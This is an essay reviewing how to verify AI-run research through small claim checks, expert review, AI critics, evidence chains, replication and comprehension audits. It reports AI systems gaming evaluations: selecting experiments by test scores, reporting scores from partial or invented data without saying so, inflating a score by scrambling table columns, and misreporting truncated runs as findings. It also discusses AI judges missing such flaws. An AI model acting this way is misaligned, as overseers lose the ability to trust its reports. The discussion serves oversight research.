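Some framing questions still seem hard to split into small claims. Suppose the safety team asks the agent for examples of lies that nobody requested, and the agent finds 300 false answers from ordinary use. Some will be honest mistakes. To separate those from lies, someone has to decide whether the model "knew" the truth and was trying to mislead, and specialists may disagree about what that would mean for a language model. A judge can check pieces of evidence, such as whether the model answered the same question correctly elsewhere. But there is no agreed rule for combining the pieces into a verdict, and a vote would only show which understanding of deception more judges hold.

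If a flaw only needs someone to notice it, one expert or a capable AI opponent can spend an hour examining the framing, and ordinary judges can do the remaining checks. The question they raise can often be reused. For example, "Does anything else in the data coincide perfectly with the label?" applies to almost any classifier, and a program can partly answer it by testing whether the prompts alone predict the labels. If people disagree about the concept itself, those who will rely on the result have to decide what they mean by it, and they can't leave that decision to judges who don't know what the result is for.

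## What has been found wrong in AI-run experiments

AI agents have now produced enough research for people to examine it and record what was wrong. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) is the most controlled study. It covers two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each takes a research task and returns a finished paper.

### Four faults in two automated research systems

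Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that either fits a hidden rule or doesn't. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The research system has to build a classifier that predicts whether a row fits the rule. Because they made all the data themselves, Luo and colleagues could test separately for four faults: convenient choice of datasets, leakage, misuse of metrics, and reporting only the experiments that came out well.

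Luo and colleagues tested how AI systems choose datasets by offering each system 20 datasets under meaningless names and asking it to pick four. The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was the best score that earlier methods had supposedly reached on it. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it was shown these scores, and 18% when it was not. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it chose any datasets, it took the first four on the list. Because they shuffled the list for every run, this was the same as choosing at random and probably did little harm. It would do more harm if a user had listed the easy datasets first.

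To test for leakage, they flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70%, and a much higher score suggests that the system used the test data in training. Neither system had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 scored above these limits in five of its 20 runs, including three scores of 100%, and Agent Laboratory did so once. The systems had scored their classifiers on only part of the test data or on new data they had made up. Some of the finished papers didn't mention this.

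The test for metrics used two equally sensible versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues arranged the data so that one version would give a lower score than the other. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 systematically picked the version with the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions. It reported only the shape version in all 20 runs that listed shapes first, and usually reported both versions when colours came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead, some of which it had made up.

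The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to take forward. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments and use a language model to pick the most promising. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score. A selector that ignored the test scores, as it should, would have made the same choices as before. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 82% of the time and never picked the one with the worst. Afterwards, it picked the worst one 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, that share rose from 1% to 10%. Some of the shift away from the best experiment may be reasonable, because a high validation score with a terrible test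 score often means there is a bug, but that doesn't justify preferring the experiment with the worst validation score.

Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the selection fault comes from the systems' design, so a better model would not necessarily remove it.

### What an auditor has to see

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, could find these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own output, so the researchers planted them by hand, for instance by changing the code so that the training data included the test data. The auditor received a description of one fault, rules for detecting it, and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

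| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. This favors claim trees, since every claim in a tree comes with a log or script, whereas a conference reviewer often has just the paper. But the agent decides which logs to attach, and to catch selective reporting, the auditor needs the logs of the experiments the agent left out.

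The false alarms are a serious problem even with full records. Suppose one project in ten has a certain fault, and an auditor catches 78% of faulty projects and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. Out of 100 projects, the auditor would flag about eight faulty ones and 27 sound ones. If the four audits raised false alarms independently, a project with none of the faults would pass all four only 23% of the time.

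Outside the laboratories, the necessary records are often missing. Far more of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined had released code than seeds or traces. Code shows how an agent ran an experiment, but usually not how many times it tried. Ding and colleagues warn that two people classifying the same systems agreed less about autonomy, novelty checks and disclosure of selection than about released files. The figures for code and traces are therefore among the more reliable in the survey, while the finding that only 38% of the systems reported any way of checking whether an idea was new is less reliable.

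They also looked at nine systems that run in a closed loop, using their own results to decide what to do next. Seven checked results inside the loop by mechanically rerunning experiments. For the eighth, the developers claimed a check that no outsider had confirmed. Only the ninth, which predates large language models, had external validation. A rerun is useful evidence that a number is real, but it repeats any mistake in the experiment's design.

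### What experts objected to

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, let experts raise any objection, whereas Luo and colleagues looked for specific faults. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional computing for experiments. One question was about the structure and control of a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections.

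The agents' engineering was good. They fixed every technical problem but one, a bug in the software that ran them, and carried out hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Judges checking the papers' numbers against the records would presumably have found that nearly all of them matched.

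The reviewers' objections were mostly about the design and the conclusions:

- The agent with the tables question tested six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".
- The personas agent appeared to have hand-picked the five main traits it studied.
- Its way of measuring the traits was weak and possibly circular.
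- It gave little justification for the size and coverage of its training data.

The personas agent had also planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from one method and dropped the other two. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which a non-expert could have spotted.

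The agents had an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the experts, including the hand-picked traits and the six statistics. However, it listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important. They usually added caveats and left the experiments unchanged. The AI reviewer did fairly well at noticing problems with framing, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might have rejected good papers as well, since they tried it on only two papers, both bad.

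Criticism sometimes led to a discovery. After the personas paper scored 3 out of 10 in an early review, the agent ran stronger experiments, including one that gave a rival method the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim. The other agent found an error on its own by rechecking the statistics after a replication seemed to reverse its result.

The experts knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on approaches of their own, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are also a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared.

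Epoch AI reports something similar with newer models. It gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. Hong's follow-up article, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a second test in November 2026. Neither those two models nor the other four in the test met the employee standard. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings.

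In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text each could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Larger counts exist, but they are harder to interpret. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) studied 103 papers by FARS, an automated system that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours. An AI reviewing service had scored and criticised each paper. Low-scoring papers drew more complaints about weak baselines, missing related work, thin statistics and too few checks of how much the results depended on particular settings. Nobody confirmed that the complaints were right, and because the scores come from the same AI reviews, the pattern may only show what that reviewer marks down.

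### How many errors people and models find in whole papers

Factored evaluation can be useful without being perfect, because ordinary review misses a great deal. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to one of two kinds of training or to a control group, then sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found only about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors.

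If every reviewer had an independent 30% chance of noticing each major error, three reviewers would together find 66% of them and five would find 83%. Real reviewers probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice. But a reviewer who has already found two fatal errors has little reason to keep looking, so the count may understate how many errors these reviewers could have found. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

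These reviewers were reading medical papers, so 30% is only a rough target for machine learning, though still a low one. A set of small checks that caught half of the major errors in a research report would be a clear improvement on one such reviewer, provided it did not also reject most sound reports.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests AI reviewers on SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in published papers. The benchmark contains 83 papers from ten scientific fields, with 91 errors that the papers' own authors admitted, mostly through corrections and otherwise through retractions. A model received each whole paper, including the figures, and had to list every error and its location. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors in one attempt and 38% in four. Only 6% of its objections matched known errors, so it raised about 15 other objections for each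 known error it found. Son and colleagues counted these as false alarms, though a few may have been genuine errors that nobody had reported.

o3's ability to find errors varied widely with the kind of error. In four attempts, it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. The weaker GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated figures. Repeated runs of the same model rarely found the same errors.

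All these models date from early 2025, and today's models would very likely do much better. The AI audit by Browning and colleagues suggests this, since it found mistakes that expert reviewers had missed in formal mathematical statements. The reviews in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also suggest it.

Son and colleagues also removed from SPOT any error that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. That would exclude most leakage, as well as test scores from data that an agent made up.

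### Sorting the flaws

The table below sorts the flaws reported in AI-run research into interaction flaws, framing flaws and single-step flaws, which a local check could catch.

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *AI for Auto-Research*, that AI-written code can run without trouble while implementing the wrong algorithm.

| Flaw | Reported by | Probable type | Reason for doubt |
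|---|---|---|---|
| Working code implements the wrong algorithm | Kong and colleagues | Single-step | Framing if no claim names the algorithm |
| Test score comes from partial or invented data | Luo and colleagues | Single-step | Framing if the report never says which data the agent used |
| Statistical error in a replication | Kirgis and colleagues | Single-step | The nature of the error is unclear |
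| Test scores decide which experiment goes forward | Luo and colleagues | Interaction | Framing if the report omits the other experiments |
| Cut-off answers count as failures of the models | Hong and colleagues | Interaction | Also a wrong conclusion from a true number |
| Advantage disappears when a rival gets equal training | Kirgis and colleagues | Interaction | Framing if the report never gives the training budgets |
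| Preference for easy datasets | Luo and colleagues | Framing | Little |
| Choice of metric depends on the order of the instructions | Luo and colleagues | Framing | May do no harm in a given case |
| Six failed statistics lead to a general conclusion | Kirgis and colleagues | Framing | The judge of the top step might notice |
| Hand-picked traits | Kirgis and colleagues | Framing | Little |
| Possibly circular measure | Kirgis and colleagues | Framing | Interaction if the circularity lies between the training data and the measure |

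The low text limit is an example of a flaw that is hard to classify. Limiting how much a model writes is reasonable, since text costs money, and 22% of the runs did give no answer. The error appears only when these facts are combined, which makes it an interaction flaw, but it could equally be described as a wrong conclusion from an accurate number. Either way, checking the simple interface claim "No run stopped because it reached the limit" would have exposed the error. Anyone could do this by counting entries in a log, but GPT-6 Astra did not.

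The conclusion from six failed statistics is different because the top step contains everything a judge needs to doubt it. Even a judge who knows nothing about the subject can see that a seventh statistic might succeed after six have failed. By the strict definition, this is a single faulty step, like the one in the tree about the banned Chinese film. But judging how much evidence the six failures provide requires knowing how many other plausible statistics there are, and that takes an expert.

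Only three of the eleven flaws look single-step, and this count probably overstates how rare such flaws are. Luo and colleagues picked their four faults in advance, and none of them is a simple slip. Experts reviewing a paper also tend to write about its design and rarely check the code line by line. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. Agents test and debug their own code, so they fix many simple mistakes before anyone else sees the result, but a badly chosen measure doesn't produce an error message. The evidence therefore suggests that the subtle flaws remaining in AI-run research are mostly outside single steps, though it comes from very few projects.

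The errors in SPOT, which come from research by people, follow a different pattern. Forty-four are probably single-step: 37 in equations or proofs, four in statistics and three in the identity of materials. Another 45, made up of 27 duplicated figures and 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures, are mostly interaction flaws, because each figure or number may look fine until somebody compares it with another. The last two errors concern the experimental setup and could be of any type.

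This even split partly reflects how Son and colleagues built the benchmark. They limited the number of duplicated figures, which would otherwise have dominated it, and some altered images are suspicious on their own. They also kept only errors that the original researchers had admitted. Researchers will usually admit that a proof is wrong but are much less likely to admit that they measured the wrong thing, so SPOT provides almost no evidence of how common framing flaws are.

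### Split review against whole-paper review

The obvious experiment is to give the same machine-learning results to two groups and have one read everything while the other checks single steps. Luo et al. and Kirgis et al. did not do this, and Schroter et al. and Son et al. did not test split review at all. Hu et al. compared whole and split texts, but in a fact-checking task.

Luo and colleagues came closest to using a claim tree, since they asked the auditor about one fault at a time. But the auditor always received the full paper, and in one condition the logs and code as well, whereas a judge in a claim tree would get only a small part of the evidence.

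Their 800 labelled projects would suit the missing comparison. Judges who each see one step might do well on the planted leaks, because they can see from the script alone that it puts test data into the training data. They would probably do badly on selective reporting unless one of the claims gave the number of experiments the system had run. Both groups would need the same logs and code. Otherwise the split reviewers might win only because they had better records, since better records alone raised a single auditor's accuracy from 51% to 74%.

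## Combining small checks with someone who understands the whole

Non-experts can do most of the checking while someone else reviews the framing and how the steps fit together, so a laboratory does not have to choose between small checks and a full expert review. The table lists five ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Premise it mainly helps | Skill it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
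| Expert-designed tree | An expert writes the claims, and non-experts check them | Steps hold together; claims cover everything | Knowing what usually goes wrong in such studies |
| AI critic | An AI system with all the files names missing claims and suspect relations, and people decide | The same, and finding a flaw without checking every step | Telling serious objections from trivial ones |
| Evidence chains | The research system ties each claim to code, data or a run | Non-experts can judge each step | Some programming |
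| Independent replication | A second team answers the original question from scratch | Claims cover everything; the result answers the question | As much as the original project |
| Comprehension audit | The people responsible explain the work to independent auditors | None directly | Experts on both sides |

Every claim in the invented probe report would still be true if the report had four of the flaws described so far: paraphrases of the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the instruction to lie coincides with the label, the baseline uses only the wording of the answers, and the agent left out failed runs on three other language models.

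### An expert writes the questions

An expert who opens the probe's data file will probably notice the ten wordings of each prompt and add the interface claim that no prompt has answers in both parts. Someone who has built classifiers before is likely to ask what else coincides with the label, and to want a baseline that takes the prompt as input. The failed runs will be found only if the expert thinks to add the claim "the report covers every run in the computing cluster's log". Non-experts can check all these claims. But an expert who works only from the agent's six claims would probably miss the ten wordings and the instruction, because the claims mention neither.

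A standard tree saves expert time only if it is reused enough. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to write one for classifiers and 20 minutes to adapt it to each report, whereas reading a report in full takes three hours. The expert then recovers the 40 hours after 15 reports.

In a typical crowdsourcing workflow, a designer splits a job into small tasks and strangers on the internet do them. A system called Turkomatic had the crowd do the splitting too. According to 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes, unsupervised workers had trouble planning. Planning succeeded for a range of tasks when the organisers recruited more knowledgeable workers and the person who wanted the work could review and edit it along the way. This supports having an expert do the splitting, and suggests that the expert should stay involved afterwards.

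Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows constrain complex work. They studied crowd teams on web-development projects and found that a workflow helped people coordinate but often kept them from changing the plan when they needed to.

AI agents change their plans too. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project meant to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions. The first design replaced the model instead, and forecast worse. If an expert had written the claim tree in advance, judges would have received questions about a correction that did not exist. Reviewers have an advantage over crowd workers because the work is finished when they see it. The expert can define success before the agent starts and write the interface claims after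 it stops. Letting judges report anything odd that no question covers would also help.

### An AI critic looks for what is missing

A critic that reads the script used to generate the probe's answers could find the paraphrases as easily as the instruction to lie. It could also find the failed runs if it had the cluster's log, and it could try a baseline that reads the prompt. People would still have to decide what counts as deception.

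Google researchers built such a critic into ScientistOne, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, *ScientistOne*, 2026). The critic looks for exaggerated claims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines before the system writes the final text. The researchers also used AI judges to audit finished papers by ScientistOne and four other systems, but the judges missed a flaw that people later confirmed.

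The flaw arose in a task about rearranging tables so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check that each value stayed in its own column. Three of the five systems produced a solution that raised its score by mixing up the columns. Five AI judges examined each solution, and at least three had to object before it counted as a violation. They caught one of the three solutions. The other two passed because only two judges objected to one and only one judge objected to the other, which was ScientistOne's own.

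A majority vote is a poor way to combine several judges' objections when people can check each objection. Suppose each of five judges has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw. A majority will notice it 16% of the time, but at least one judge will notice it 83% of the time. If each judge also objects to 5% of sound solutions, acting on any single objection flags 23% of those, compared with 0.1% under a majority vote. The extra false alarms may be acceptable when a person can check an objection by comparing a few rows before and after. Real judges tend to miss the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller.

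People can also correct an AI critic by finding evidence it didn't have. Wang and colleagues had people review 20 selected claims that an AI auditor had labelled, and the reviewers kept 14 of the labels. For five of the other six claims, they found supporting records that the auditor did not have.

Whoever makes the decision must be able to rank objections by seriousness, because the AI reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues listed serious problems among many minor ones. Kong and colleagues add that automated reviews can be coherent but lenient, and that people can manipulate them.

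### Evidence attached to every claim

Several research systems now produce the bottom level of a claim tree as they work. *XScientist* (2026) mentions Kosmos, which links the statements in its reports to publications or to notebooks of code. ScientistOne follows a stricter standard called chain of evidence, under which each kind of claim must lead back to a particular kind of source:

- A citation must lead to a real publication that is consistent with what the paper says about it.
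- A number must lead to a recorded output, such as a line in a log.
- A description of a method must lead to the code that implements it.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims by reasoning that a reader can verify.

ScientistOne tags each factual claim with its source while drafting, and later checks the claims against those sources. Its 15 papers contained 639 numerical claims, and 627 were within 5% of the value in the log line they cited. Most of the 12 mismatches came from mistakes by the checking program, such as reading the "80GB" in a hardware description as a result.

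Meng and colleagues then audited 15 papers from each of the five systems. The rerun check below covers only 12 papers per system, because scores on one task depend on the hardware.

| System | Score matched on rerun | Method matched code | References that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
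| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |

The AI Scientist v2 was poorly suited to these tasks, so its method-and-code figure is hard to compare with the others. In four of its seven failed score checks, the reported score came from a different run than the submitted code. One paper reported 25.39 instead of 22.79. A non-expert with the logs could have caught this.

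Google's account, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), calls the system an experimental prototype and divides the standard into two requirements. Every claim must have a chain of evidence, and the chain must support the claim. Meng and Pfister call the first requirement completeness, but it applies only to claims that are already in the paper. The probe report would probably pass the whole audit, because its score comes out the same on a rerun, its code does what the report says, and none of its four flaws breaks a chain of evidence.

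Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their audit covers structural integrity, not scientific correctness, and they have not measured how many failures it misses. An AI reviewer still rejected nine of ScientistOne's 15 papers. It complained most often that the five systems' papers lacked comparisons with published methods and relied on indirect measures of performance, which are both framing problems.

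Good records save an auditor a lot of work. Wang and colleagues built XCIENTIST, a system that tracks the sources, code and runs behind each claim, and compared it with three other systems. For each claim, an auditor with a fixed budget checked whether the cited sources, code or experiments matched it.

| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems together |
|---|---|---|
| Claim records checked | 362 | 344 |
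| Confirmed mismatches | 3 | 14 |
| Not verifiable within the budget | 26 | 172 |
| Mismatches found among these after a longer search | 1 | 34 |

XCIENTIST did better mostly because the auditor could reach a verdict on its claims more often. The longer search found support for most of the unverifiable claims, but about a fifth of the other systems' unverifiable claims were unsupported, so a missing record is a reason for some suspicion. The comparison is rough because each system made different claims.

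### A second team that starts from the question

Rerunning the agent's code repeats its design. In an independent replication, a second team gets the question but not the first team's claims, data or code, so it does not inherit the way the first team split up the problem. For the probe, the question might be "Can internal activity show when this model is lying in ordinary use?" Suppose the second team collects lies from a game in which the model gains by bluffing, trains its own probe and reaches 75%. The two teams then try each probe on the other's data, with these invented results:

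| | First team's answers | Second team's answers |
|---|---|---|
| First team's probe | 96% | 53% |
| Second team's probe | 74% | 75% |

Anyone can see that the first probe works only on the data it came from. The paraphrases and the instruction to lie could each explain this, and someone with more skill would have to find out which did. The replication might also expose the weak baseline if the second team builds a better one, but it would not reveal the failed runs on other language models unless the team happened to try those models.

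This takes as much skill as the first project, although AI agents could do much of the work. The value of agreement depends on how differently the teams worked. Suppose 30% of results of this kind are wrong, and a replication confirms 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. After a successful replication, the chance that the result is wrong is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 5%

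If the second team shares the first team's habits and confirms 60% of the wrong results, the chance is 24%.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss AI agents that do alignment research. They expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training processes. Using a different model may not be enough, since Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same weaknesses when they repeated an experiment with another developer's model. A second agent might well tell the language model to lie too, because that is the easiest way to get labelled answers. The laboratory could require a different source of lies, but someone would first have to realise that the source matters.

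There is little evidence yet on replications of AI-run research that start from only the research question. Ding and colleagues give an example from chemistry of why reruns are not enough. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, and later scrutiny showed how much this success depended on its method of identifying them. Repeating the same identification would not have exposed that dependence.

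### Asking whether anyone understands the work

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by looking at the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Small checks mostly evaluate outputs. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could judge new research in string theory, even with the task split up and AI systems debating the issues for them. He expects research at the level of top human experts to be easier to evaluate than research far beyond that level.

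A weak check of the output can be enough when there is also evidence about the process that produced it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a manager's code review catches an employee's innocent mistakes but would miss bugs the employee had hidden on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager also has reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding any. Similarly, passed checks are stronger evidence when the agent that did the work rarely exploited gaps in its instructions on tasks where people could verify everything.

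The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose examine the people in the process. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and study it. They then question the people responsible, at short notice and for perhaps ninety minutes. Those people may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The standard has three tiers:

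| Required understanding | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and the reasons for research decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the laboratory pauses the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that somebody understands it. If a unit fails repeatedly, it can lose permission to release anything, and the laboratory may have to withdraw earlier releases. Contributors can appeal, and a failure should not count against them in performance reviews.

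The audit tests whether people understand the result, not whether it is correct, so a team can pass with a wrong result or fail with a correct one that nobody can explain. A researcher who has to explain where the probe's labels came from might notice the problem immediately. But one who sincerely believes that requested lies are a good substitute for real ones could explain everything well and pass.

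The proposal also has two limitations here. First, it requires only one contributor to understand each aspect, so a team can divide its understanding much as a claim tree divides the checking, although the auditors do ask how the components work together. Second, it requires less understanding of the findings than of the code, but many framing flaws concern what the findings mean. A laboratory could perhaps make up for this by having auditors ask the expert who designed the claim tree what the tree leaves out.

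If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Finding one failure reveals a general loss of understanding, but is little evidence about any particular unaudited result.

No laboratory has tried these audits, but Bodkin and colleagues offer some evidence that they are needed. In a sample of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewing AI-assisted code in mid-2026 wrote 36% as many comments per line as reviewers had written on all code in early 2024. Reviewers may comment less for other reasons, though.

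### A filter for scarce experts

Small checks can save experts from reading reports with obvious faults, even if they never settle whether a result is sound. Of the 48 papers from the four systems that Meng and colleagues compared with ScientistOne, 18 reported a score that a rerun did not reproduce. Some of these failures had technical causes, such as missing files, but all were reasons to send the paper back before an expert read it. The expert could then concentrate on the design and the conclusions.

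Pal and Mueller designed their tool for a similar purpose. It maps the weaknesses reported in the FARS papers so that experts can decide where to look. They say it does not validate claims or replace expert review. The AI reviewer's overall scores would help little in choosing papers, since about three-quarters of the scores fell between 5 and 6.

Filtering reports with small checks only works if an expert reads the ones that pass. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 30 have a flaw in a single step, 15 have a flaw in how the steps interact or how the result is framed, and 55 are sound. The checks catch 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and never reject a sound report. On average 71.5 reports pass, and 16.5 of those are flawed. The share of flawed reports falls from 45% to 23%, which is a large improvement for little expert time. But 13.5 of the 16.5 are from the second group, so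 more checks of the same kind would hardly help.

An accurate record that "all 40 checks passed" may still lead a manager to assume, without justification, that the risk is far below 23%. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger for overall safety assessments, which combine many results into one estimate of how safe a new model is. Even if each result is correct, the assessment can be badly overconfident because the results share assumptions. Suppose a laboratory runs three tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, but the figure could be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same probe. Every step in each test's claim tree could pass without anyone asking a judge whether the tests are independent.

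Using a filter can also make its track record less reliable. If a flawed report has a 20% chance of passing and the agent may submit it five times with small changes, at least one version will pass 67% of the time. Training agents on the verdicts could have a stronger effect, because they would learn which errors the judges miss. A laboratory should at least count the submissions and keep some of its checks out of training.

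It can also measure how reliable a pass is by planting known flaws in sound projects and counting how many get through. If 15 of 20 planted framing flaws pass every check, nobody should treat a pass as evidence about the framing. The miss rate is probably higher for unfamiliar flaws, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of. Bodkin and colleagues mention a related proposal for testing whether a laboratory's oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage experiments.
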